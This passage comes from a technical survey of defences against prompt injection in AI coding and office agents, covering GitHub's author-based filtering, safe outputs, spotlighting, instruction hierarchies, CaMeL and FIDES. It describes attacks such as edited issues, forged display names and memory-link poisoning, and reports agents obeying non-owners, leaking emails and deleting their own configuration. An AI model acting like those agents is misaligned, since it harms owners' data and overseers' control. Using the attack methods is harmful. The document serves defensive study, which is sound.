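- The issue's author was a genuine outsider with no role in the repository.
- The agent had to fetch the issue through the gateway.
- The minimum was at unapproved or higher.

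If the activation step had put the issue in the prompt, the filter would have made no difference. A team that wants an agent to answer strangers' issues has to let it read them, so the team would probably have lowered the filter's minimum to none.

The filter also would not have stopped the agent from reading the stolen file, because the filter treats everything in a private repository as approved. A narrower credential is therefore a more reliable defence against GitLost than filtering by author.

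### Rules for reading and writing

Integrity filtering is one half of a more general design, decentralised information flow control, which tracks data by attaching labels to it. Every item, agent and place to write has a confidentiality label and an integrity label, and each label is a set of tags. Let C(x) stand for the confidentiality tags of x and I(x) for its integrity tags. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". The rules that GitHub Next gives are then:

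- The agent may read an item if C(item) ⊆ C(agent) and I(agent) ⊆ I(item).
- The agent may write to a place if C(agent) ⊆ C(place) and I(place) ⊆ I(agent).

The reading rule lets the agent read an item only if the agent has clearance for it and the item meets the workflow's minimum trust level. The writing rule stops the agent from putting private data in less restricted places and from changing anything that requires more trust than the agent has.

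For example, suppose each integrity level has its own tag and the tags of the levels below it. A workflow whose minimum level is approved has the integrity tags {unapproved, approved}. The maintainer's comment has the same two tags, so the agent may read it. The stranger's report has no integrity tags. Because {unapproved, approved} is not a subset of the empty set, the gateway removes the report.

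Suppose the workflow may also read the private repository with the unreleased security fixes, which has the confidentiality tag "fixes". The agent's confidentiality label is then {fixes}, so it may read that repository's files. The public issue thread has no confidentiality tags. Since {fixes} is not contained in the empty set, the agent may not comment in the thread, although it could comment on an issue in the private repository. If the main branch requires the merged tag, which the agent lacks, the agent may not write to that branch either, and a person would have to merge its proposal.

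The strict rule from the first section lowers a run's rights whenever the run reads something less trusted. GitHub instead fixes the run's level in advance and hides anything below it. The agent therefore keeps its rights throughout the run, but someone has to choose the right level for each workflow beforehand. Stony Brook's researchers criticized older strict-integrity systems for requiring the same choice. GitHub's confidentiality rule is more restrictive than the strict rule about recipients, because it counts everything the agent is cleared to read, even if the agent never opens it.

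GitHub divides the work between two programs. A guard built for GitHub looks at each item and assigns its tags. A second program compares the sets of tags without using their meanings. To cover another source, such as Jira, GitHub would need to write a new guard but could keep the second program unchanged. Until it does, the filter applies only to text that the agent gets from GitHub through the gateway or GitHub's command-line tool. Web pages and files that a job has already downloaded to disk don't pass through the filter. Those files could include an outsider's configuration file like the ones that worked so well in GitInject.

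GitHub did not enforce all of these rules at first. In mid-2026 the gateway recorded confidentiality tags but did not act on them, and GitHub Next acknowledged that the filter could not prevent leaks between repositories. The private-to-public restrictions that appeared in July apparently prevent some of those leaks.

Part of this protection depends on which repositories a team lets a workflow read. If the team names particular private repositories, which takes a minute, GitHub derives a rule and the gateway enforces it, so the workflow can write only to places with matching tags. If the team allows all public repositories, the workflow may write anywhere, which is reasonable because it has no private data to leak. The default setting allows every repository and also leaves writes unrestricted, even though the workflow may then be able to read private repositories, as in GitLost.

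### Proposing changes instead of making them

GitHub uses the term "safe outputs" for its way of holding back writes. It works the same way whoever wrote the text that the agent read. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and the architecture page describe the following process:

1. The agent runs with a read-only token. When it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that only writes the request to a file.
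2. After the agent has finished, a separate job gives the file to another model, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy.
3. A job with permission to write compares each request with the workflow's settings, cleans the text and carries out the requests that pass.

The settings specify which kinds of writes the workflow may request and how many. For example, GitHub describes limiting an agent to three pull requests per run. By default, a request can affect only the issue or pull request that started the run, so an outsider can't redirect it to a different thread. The cleaning removes credentials and links to untrusted domains. Each writing job gets as few permissions as possible, so one that only opens issues can't change code.

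Suppose a triage workflow in the upload bug's project is allowed only to add one label and post one comment. The stranger's log could lead the agent to try to push code or close a report about a security hole, but the workflow can't do either. These limits are the most dependable part of GitHub's design because they hold even if the agent follows every instruction in the log.

The stranger could still influence the label and the comment. GitHub's specification acknowledges that an agent may produce text that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation. The limits apply to the number and kind of writes, but a single comment was enough for GitLost. A code review that overlooks a planted flaw, like the one in GitInject, would also be within the limits.

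The model in the second step is supposed to catch some of these cases. GitHub's architecture page states that this model must return a safe verdict before any write goes ahead, but teams can let it warn instead of blocking the write. On 12 July 2026, a workflow in GitHub's own repository opened a pull request after the model had "failed to produce results", with a note from GitHub asking for manual review. An outsider who can mislead the first model may also be able to mislead the second, so this step is less dependable than the fixed limits.

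Some agents keep notes from one run to the next, which gives outsiders another way to influence them. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues labelled the instructions in 288 workflow files by hand for *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) and found that 18.1% mention such notes. An outsider could plant text in the notes through a workflow that reads strangers' text, and a stricter workflow could later use it. GitHub therefore stores the notes separately for each integrity level. These notes are not kept in the general cache of downloaded components involved in the Cline case.

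### Where the levels mislead

The levels depend on a person's relationship to the project. That relationship is easy to look up, but it is only a rough guide to whether an agent should act on the person's text.

In a private repository, the levels hardly distinguish between people. An intern's comment and the head of security's comment both count as approved, and lockdown mode doesn't apply. Text from outside the company can count as approved too, for example when a support form copies customers' messages into a private issue tracker. Raising the minimum to merged would hide those messages, but also every discussion among employees. The team can block individual accounts, but if a single account posts all the customers' messages, blocking it hides them all.

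A different weakness of the merged level is that it ignores who wrote the text. A maintainer who merges a stranger's patch has usually checked that the code works, but may not have looked for sentences in the documentation or test data that could mislead an agent. The whole patch still gets the highest level. The level covers merged pull requests and the commits in them, so the stranger's description of the patch may also count as merged. Even if that patch is never merged, one accepted spelling correction is enough to raise a person's later comments to the unapproved level.

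Approval labels raise similar problems. The rule on GitHub's reference page checks only whether the item has the label, not who added it or whether the author edited the text afterwards. The past contributor in the upload bug thread can't push code, but could approve the stranger's report for an agent that proposes code. The stranger could then add an instruction to the report. RyotaK used this kind of edit against Claude Code Action.

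An agent may be able to approve text itself. GitHub recommends that a triage workflow read incoming issues first and act as a gate for the agents that change code. One of GitHub Next's sample configurations accepts a label named "triaged" as approval, and a triage agent might well apply a label with that name to every issue it has sorted. A stranger's text could then pass the filter without a person's approval. A team can prevent this by reserving the approval label for people and leaving it off the triage agent's list of allowed labels.

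Reactions are safer in one respect, because the gateway checks the role of the person who reacted. But people already use a thumbs-up to mean "I agree" or "thanks". Once a team turns the feature on, a collaborator who thanks a stranger for a comment with a thumbs-up also approves the comment for the agents, perhaps without knowing that the feature exists.

The block list also has a gap, because GitHub doesn't apply it to the setup steps that some workflows run before the agent starts. Only the minimum level and the list of repositories apply to those steps, so a spam detector with its minimum level set to none could collect a blocked user's text during setup and pass it to the agent.

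The filter doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, since everything the attacker posts from it will count as approved. Safe outputs would still limit what the agent could do with that text.

### What filtering by author costs

Much of the downside of this filtering falls on newcomers to a project. By default, an agent that summarises open bugs or looks for duplicates ignores their reports until somebody approves them. Open-source projects often depend on newcomers to find faults that their own developers never see.

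Maintainers must read a report themselves before letting it through. An approval label applies to an issue or pull request, so useful comments by outsiders may each need their own reaction. Large organisations can reduce the work a little by keeping their lists of trusted users, blocked users and labels in one place for all workflows. Such lists help with people who come back often, but not with someone who reports a single bug.

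The omissions are also easy to miss. An agent that requests a single issue gets an error, as in the OpenFeature case, and can report the problem, but an agent that requests a list just gets a shorter list. If ten strangers have reported the upload bug and no insider has, the agent might write in a weekly summary that nobody is having trouble with uploads, and a maintainer who relies on the summary would have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

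The summary page for each run lists the number of items the filter removed, by tool and user, and maintainers can download the logs of all runs in which it removed something. GitHub Next suggests starting with the minimum level set to approved, reading these records and then adjusting the level. That is good advice for a new workflow, but few teams are likely to keep reading the logs of one that seems to work. It would help more if the agent's published summary included the number of items removed.

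Besides improving security, the filter saves money because the model reads fewer comments. GitHub recommends raising the minimum level when a workflow exceeds its budget, which could tempt a team to exclude outsiders just to cut costs.

Nobody has published a count of the levels teams choose. A log from GitHub's own repository shows its AI Moderator running with the minimum level set to "none" and access to every repository its token could reach. The low minimum makes sense for a moderator, which has to read spam to find it. The wide access is harder to justify, although it does no harm if the token itself is narrowly scoped.

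In the study of workflow files, 9.4% of the 288 files tell the agent how to deal with untrusted instructions. This evidence is indirect because the study covered only the instructions, not the settings above them where the filter is configured, so the other files may still be well protected. Still, the low figure suggests that most teams rely on GitHub's defaults or settings they have chosen rather than on warnings to the model.

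Some of those settings may come from other projects. Of the 365 projects in the study, 108 used at least one workflow file stored in another project's repository. A minimum level that suits a company whose employees write all the issues could be wrong for a project that depends on strangers' bug reports, and the person who reuses the file may never look at the line that sets the level.

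## Telling the model who wrote what: marked text and ranked instructions

GitHub's filter keeps the stranger's bug report away from the agent. An operator who wants the agent to read the report can instead tell the model where the text came from and how much to trust it. The agent can then read everything without the maintainer having to approve anything, but the protection depends on how the model responds. GitLab's tags around untrusted content and Supabase's warnings around query results both work this way.

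### Marking text from outside

Microsoft researchers named this approach spotlighting. The software changes the appearance of outside text before the model receives it, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in that text. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three forms on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. The attack success rates below are for GPT-3.5 Turbo summarising the documents.

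| Form | What the software does | Attack success rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50–60% | |
| Delimiters | Puts a symbol before and after the text | About half of that | An outsider who learns the symbols can type them |
| Interleaved marks | Replaces every space with a mark, as in "large^uploads^fail" | 3.1% | Text without spaces gets no marks, and the method suits code badly |
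| Encoding | Converts the text to base64, a standard code of letters and digits | 0.0% | Weaker models misread the encoded text |

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and the test counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. An attacker who wants a private file doesn't need that, and would rather the assistant finished its task as usual.

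Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because they are easy to forge. For interleaved marks, they suggest choosing a new random mark for each run. An outsider's chance of guessing a mark of k characters from a set of N is 1 in N^k, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. Encoding is also vulnerable if the software merely swaps letters by a fixed rule, because an outsider can write gibberish that the swap turns into a readable instruction.

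Google tried marking text in Gemini by inserting a mark every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this works mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, the marks mainly make certain words harder to recognise and do less to show the model who wrote the text, so an attack in different words may get through.

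Summarising is also an easy case, because the model never has to do what the text says. But to fix the upload bug, an agent has to follow the stranger's steps for reproducing it, and a system prompt that forbids obeying marked text also forbids following those steps.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices. People who could imitate the tones made free calls until the companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting makes instructions and data easier to tell apart, but the model still receives both through one channel, and the researchers see no straightforward way to give current language models a second one.

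### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to build the distinction into the model. They ranked the application developer's system message first, the user's messages second and the results of tool calls last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

The model learns this from two kinds of training example:

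- In the first, lower-ranked text agrees with higher-ranked text. The researchers take a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it into parts and place the parts at different ranks. The correct answer is the poem that the whole request would have produced.
- In the second, the texts conflict. The correct answer is the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

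For web browsing, a second model was rewarded whenever the instructions it planted in search results confused the first model. The first model then trained on the answers it had given when the results contained no planted instructions.

The method increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on, including instructions planted in the results of other tools. A system message that only described the ranks worked much less well. The trained model was more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work.

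For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a search result or tool result as one to ignore, however useful it was. That does no harm when the user wants a basketball score, but it matters a great deal for a bug tracker, where an agent trained this way might ignore the stranger's advice to retry with a larger file.

The ranks also work badly for a thread with several authors, because they depend on how text arrives, regardless of who wrote it. When the assistant fetches the upload bug thread, all three comments arrive as a single tool result and get the lowest rank. The maintainer's comment about the configuration format therefore gets no more weight than the stranger's log, even though the maintainer is also the user.

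A stranger's text can even reach the model with a higher rank than it should have. Cline's workflow put the issue title straight into the prompt, where a model would normally find its user's instructions. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training teaches models to give text with a privileged label more influence, so correct labelling by the surrounding software becomes a security requirement. If the software labels a stranger's text as privileged, a model that follows ranks well will give that text too much influence.

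OpenAI has built a similar order into its *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under what OpenAI calls the chain of command, each instruction has an authority level, and the model should put higher levels first. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the levels in the early 2025 version, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, default guidelines and untrusted text. That is more levels than Wallace and colleagues used, but the extra ones separate OpenAI from its customers, and the stranger and the past contributor are still together at the lowest level.

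### A rank for every author

A project could instead give each author a rank, with the maintainer first, the past contributor second and the stranger third. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such ranks. They wrapped each instruction in a numbered tag and told the model that the instruction with the lower number takes priority.

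Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the coding half, the model writes a short program under 12 style instructions, about half of which are overridden by a higher-ranked one. The model passes only if the program works and follows every instruction that isn't overridden. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the whole benchmark, with 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two ranks.

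The all-or-nothing scoring makes the models look worse than they are. A model that followed each of six winning style instructions 92% of the time, independently, would pass about 61% of the tasks, roughly GPT-5.4's score on the coding half with its reasoning set to high. Accuracy was up to 24 points lower with 12 ranks than with six, but the six-rank version contained no conflicts, so the drop isn't due only to the number of ranks.

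The most worrying result is that models' performance changed when the researchers adjusted the rank numbers without changing their order. In a variant where higher numbers win, they changed each number by up to three, and at least 8% of the tasks switched between pass and fail for five of the six models. A platform could not use a permission check that gave a different answer because somebody's rank went from 61 to 63.

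Training may improve this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that handles five levels of instructions and accounts for how serious each violation is. According to the paper, no published method had gone beyond three or four levels.

Even a model that ranked authors perfectly would not solve the problem of permissions. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to "follow as many instructions as possible" and to use the ranks only when instructions conflict. If the stranger asks the assistant to drop the old configuration format, the assistant follows the maintainer's conflicting comment instead. If the stranger asks it to fetch files from the private repository, the instruction stands because nobody in the thread has contradicted it. The maintainer would have to forbid each harmful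 action in advance. Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to test attacks. They state their instructions openly and assume that a trusted party assigns the ranks.

### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

Models also misjudge who may give them instructions when nobody has ranked the speakers. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents built with OpenClaw. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner, but other people could reach it by email or Discord. They could run commands and had no restrictions on their tools.

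The agents did most of what non-owners asked, unless a request looked obviously suspicious. One researcher told an agent called Ash that an email problem was urgent and asked for a table of recent messages. Ash supplied 124 records and then, on request, the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for that instead. This resembles the salary case, with the agent's own judgement as the only access control.

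A different researcher got Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in Ash's memory file. The link was in Ash's own notes, but it pointed to a GitHub page that the researcher, a non-owner, could edit. Later additions to the page led Ash to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the server.

These are case studies and give no failure rates. The researchers also describe attacks that didn't work, including encoded instructions in a fake system broadcast. The setup was much more permissive than a company would or should choose.

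### Names in the text and names from the platform

One of the tests shows why an agent should identify people by user ID rather than display name. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

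Discord assigns each user a permanent ID, while the user chooses the display name. GitHub requires people to log in before commenting, so it records which account posted each comment and stores the account's name separately from the text. A stranger can't change that record but can write anything in the comment, including a first line saying that the maintainer wrote it.

A model receives everything in one stream, so the software has to write the account name into the text, and an outsider can imitate the format it uses. *When Context Gets Root* cites an attack called ChatInject, which makes a tool result seem to contain a higher-ranked message by copying the format that marks such messages.

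Software can keep an outsider from forging its marking characters by deleting any copies from the comment before adding its own. Hines and colleagues suggest using a character reserved for private use, which ordinary text shouldn't contain. But deleting characters doesn't stop an outsider from writing a sentence that merely sounds as if it came from the developer.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

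The tests of spotlighting and early training methods used fixed collections of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued that a real attacker would study the defence first. They tested 12 defences with programs that try a wording, score the result and refine the most promising versions. They also held a competition with over 500 participants.

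Against spotlighting, the fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and the adaptive ones more than 95% of the time. People found 265 attacks that worked. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Attacks on the trained defences usually imitated system-level instructions. Attacks on marked text often presented the attacker's action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Knowing that the text came from outside doesn't help the model much here, because the user had asked the model to look for outside information.

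The 95% figure may not apply to every product, for two reasons. Nasr and colleagues say the spotlighting they tested used delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues had rejected, so the figure is weak evidence about interleaved marks or encoding. Their programs also had plenty of computing power and feedback on each attempt. A stranger who posts an issue gets less feedback, though anyone can copy a public workflow and practise on the copy, as Khan did with Cline's.

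In 2025, skilled people were still better attackers than the automated search, succeeding every time on a selected subset of the tests, compared with 69% for the search. OpenAI has since built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it says found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Persistent, tailored attacks are therefore likely to become easier to carry out.

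### Success rates and the number of attempts

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those in the early studies. The most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's models, and several of these figures come from tests by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder reports the general tests in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 results.

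| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General test, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
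| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test | 15 | 2.0% |

In a browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, though the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. This is a big improvement on Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's own browser test, which allowed 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, or 1.4% with safeguards. Opus 5.5 also complied with none of GitHub's hidden attacks in a replay, but each attack was tried only once.

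An attack success rate of zero covers only the attacks that testers tried. Opus 4.6 achieved that rate in coding, but VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker later succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. Either the newer model was more vulnerable or the newer attacks were stronger.

A low rate per attempt can become a high one overall. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

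- P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For Opus 4.5, with p = 4.7%, the formula and the measurements compare as follows:

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because the attempts aren't independent. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and always fail in others, so a failed attempt suggests that the next one will probably fail too. The formula therefore overestimates the risk to a single well-defended target, but it could underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure.

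For Opus 5, a 2.0% rate over 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt. Under the same assumption, the rate would reach about 13% after 100 attempts and 74% after 1,000. The true figures are probably lower, for the reason just given.

An attacker who doesn't care which project they compromise has an easier time. Someone who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 projects, all as well protected as the test scenarios, would expect to compromise about 20 of them. That average holds whether or not the attempts are independent. Opening an issue on GitHub is free, although a thousand similar issues would be easy to notice.

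### Marks alongside enforced limits

A limit that software enforces outside the model holds no matter how many times someone tries to get past it. Marked text and ranked instructions can't guarantee this, so they are a poor reason to give an agent a broader access token or a weaker filter.

They are more useful for decisions that the limits leave to the model. Suppose the workflow may post one comment in the upload bug thread. The software can't judge whether the comment is right, but it can show the model each author's account name and role, which GitHub already records. The model is then more likely to say that the fix must keep the old configuration format, even if the stranger has confidently suggested dropping it. It can also report that a package recommendation came from someone with no role in the project, which gives the maintainer a reason to check it. Most such disagreements involve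 no attacker, and an occasional mistake results only in a bad comment.

The software and the model can both use the same record of who wrote each piece of text, provided that the software uses it to decide what the agent may do and the model uses it only to decide what to write.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft, which developed spotlighting, combines it with hardened system prompts and a detector. According to the article, Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which tracks labels outside the model and blocks forbidden information flows whatever the model does.

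## Separating the planner from untrusted text: CaMeL and FIDES

If one model both reads untrusted text and chooses which tools to call, the text can affect the choice, even if the software clearly marks its source. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and stores the results.

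Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch it. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller saves as VAR2 and shows to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call. Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

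The main drawback of the strict rule from the first section is that a run loses rights as soon as it reads an outsider's text. With this separation, the privileged model can keep all of the user's rights because it reads nothing that an outsider wrote.

Willison nevertheless called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Text shown to the user could also persuade them to copy encoded private data and paste it into an attacker's website.

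### What outside text can still choose

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The privileged model plans to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name from them, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model does the extracting, so someone who can edit the notes can make it return a different address or the name of a confidential file. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the wrong document or sends it to the wrong person.

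The DeepMind team, Debenedetti and colleagues, designed CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) in 2025 to close this gap. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When a line needs something from outside text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
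4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values passed to it and their records, and then allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL calls the records in step 4 "capabilities". They are tags on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are permissions to use a resource. Each policy is a short Python function that returns a decision and the reason for it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes.

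In the meeting example, a policy could allow the assistant to send documents only to addresses the user has approved. If the quarantined model returned any other address, the software could refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then never sees the user's documents.

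### A customer's ticket in CaMeL

Suppose a support employee asks an assistant to summarise a customer's ticket, look up the customer's account and reply. The privileged model might write this program:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(current_ticket)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise the problem", ticket.text)
account = look_up_account(ticket.customer_id)
reply   = ask_quarantined("Draft a reply", summary, account)
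show_employee(summary)
post_reply(current_ticket, reply)
```

Suppose also that the help desk has two policies. The assistant may look up an account only if the customer number comes from the help desk's login record, and it may post a reply only if the customer is allowed to read everything that went into it. The interpreter would keep these records:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
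| Customer number | Login record | Staff and this customer |
| Ticket text | This customer | Staff and this customer |
| Summary | This customer, through the quarantined model | Staff and this customer |
| Account details | Company database | Staff and this customer |
| Reply | This customer and the company database | Staff and this customer |

An instruction in the ticket to search other customers' tickets has no effect, because the program has no line that searches them. A badly written program might take the customer number from the ticket's text, where an attacker could put someone else's number. The login policy would then block the lookup, because the customer supplied the number.

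The reply policy also prevents accidental leaks. If the program used the engineers' internal notes in the reply, the permitted readers would be:

- D(reply) = {staff, customer} ∩ {staff} = {staff}

The customer can read the ticket, so the interpreter would block the reply. This applies the strict rule about recipients to one value instead of the whole run. The assistant could still use the notes in a summary for the employee.

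The customer can still mislead people. Text they plant could make the quarantined model write in the summary that an engineer has already promised a refund, or draft a reply in which the company accepts blame for the fault. The policies would allow both because the sources and readers are permitted, and neither policy checks whether the text is true.

The design works less well if the employee only says "deal with this ticket". The privileged model must then write the program before anyone has told it what the ticket is about. It can write a branch for each likely case, such as a billing question or an outage, and have the quarantined model classify the ticket. But if the customer says the fault began after they followed a particular help page, the sensible next step is to open that page, and the program may have no branch for that. The upload bug is harder still, because the maintainer wants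 a code change that depends on what the stranger reported.

### AgentDojo and the cost of CaMeL

Most measurements of these designs come from AgentDojo, the simulation that missed most of GitInject's pipeline attacks. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel booking service and a Slack workspace, and has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *AgentDojo* (2024). The planted text appears where outside data naturally would, such as in the body of an email, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Ordinary code then checks the result, for instance whether the agent transferred money.

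The CaMeL paper says that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Hempel, Loose and colleagues later ran it with three other models (*KAIROS*, 2026). They found that it stopped nearly every attack, but with two of the models it completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL |
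|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% |

These figures probably understate how well CaMeL would work in an office. CaMeL is meant to ask the user in doubtful cases, but Hempel and colleagues enforced its policies with nobody present to approve a refused call. The results are therefore a fairer guide to automated jobs that nobody watches. Hempel and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with a system of their own, and they ran each test only once.

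CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent, according to figures from its creators cited by Hempel and colleagues. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports a delay of more than ten seconds when the quarantined model reads ten emails. It also reports that reusing programs already known to be safe, and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of a model, can cut tokens and delay by up to half.

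AgentDojo suits a system that plans everything in advance. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that are more open-ended. Twenty of these involve GitHub. Some of the outside text in the new benchmark contains instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the models tested. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

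### FIDES: labels on the conversation

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it attaches a label to the conversation and to every piece of data. In the simplest version, the label says whether data is trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. A more detailed label lists the people who may read the data and those who may have written it. Lists of readers combine as in the strict rule about recipients, while lists of writers grow. If W(x) stands for the possible writers of x, then data made from x and y gets:

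- W(x, y) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

The conversation starts out trusted. When part of a tool's result is less trusted, the software puts that part in a hidden variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner could still see a ticket's number and date if those come from the help desk's own software.

The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool unread or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into another hidden variable. The planner can also read a variable itself, but that lowers the conversation's label, and the planner then can't take actions that require a trusted conversation.

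The software checks two main policies before a tool call. An action with consequences must come from a trusted conversation, and data may go only where every reader is allowed to see it. A policy can also treat the parts of a call differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting a message based on a web search.

Limited-format answers let the planner get a little information about untrusted text while lowering the conversation's label less than free text would. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails asks for a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model for a yes or no and opens only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The label records the answer's format, so a policy can accept a yes or no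 where it would reject free text.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from m options carries at most log₂ m bits. That is too little for an outsider to write a new instruction, but the bits add up over several questions. After ten yes-or-no questions about a ticket, its author could have steered the planner to any of up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. Even one bit can do damage if the question is whether to issue a refund, so the safety of a limited answer depends on what the planner does with it as well as on its length.

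### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. They also tested the ordinary agent with label checks but no hidden variables, so that its conversation became untrusted whenever it read untrusted text. This setup is close to the strict rule from the first section, so the middle column gives a rough measure of how much that rule limits an agent.

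| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

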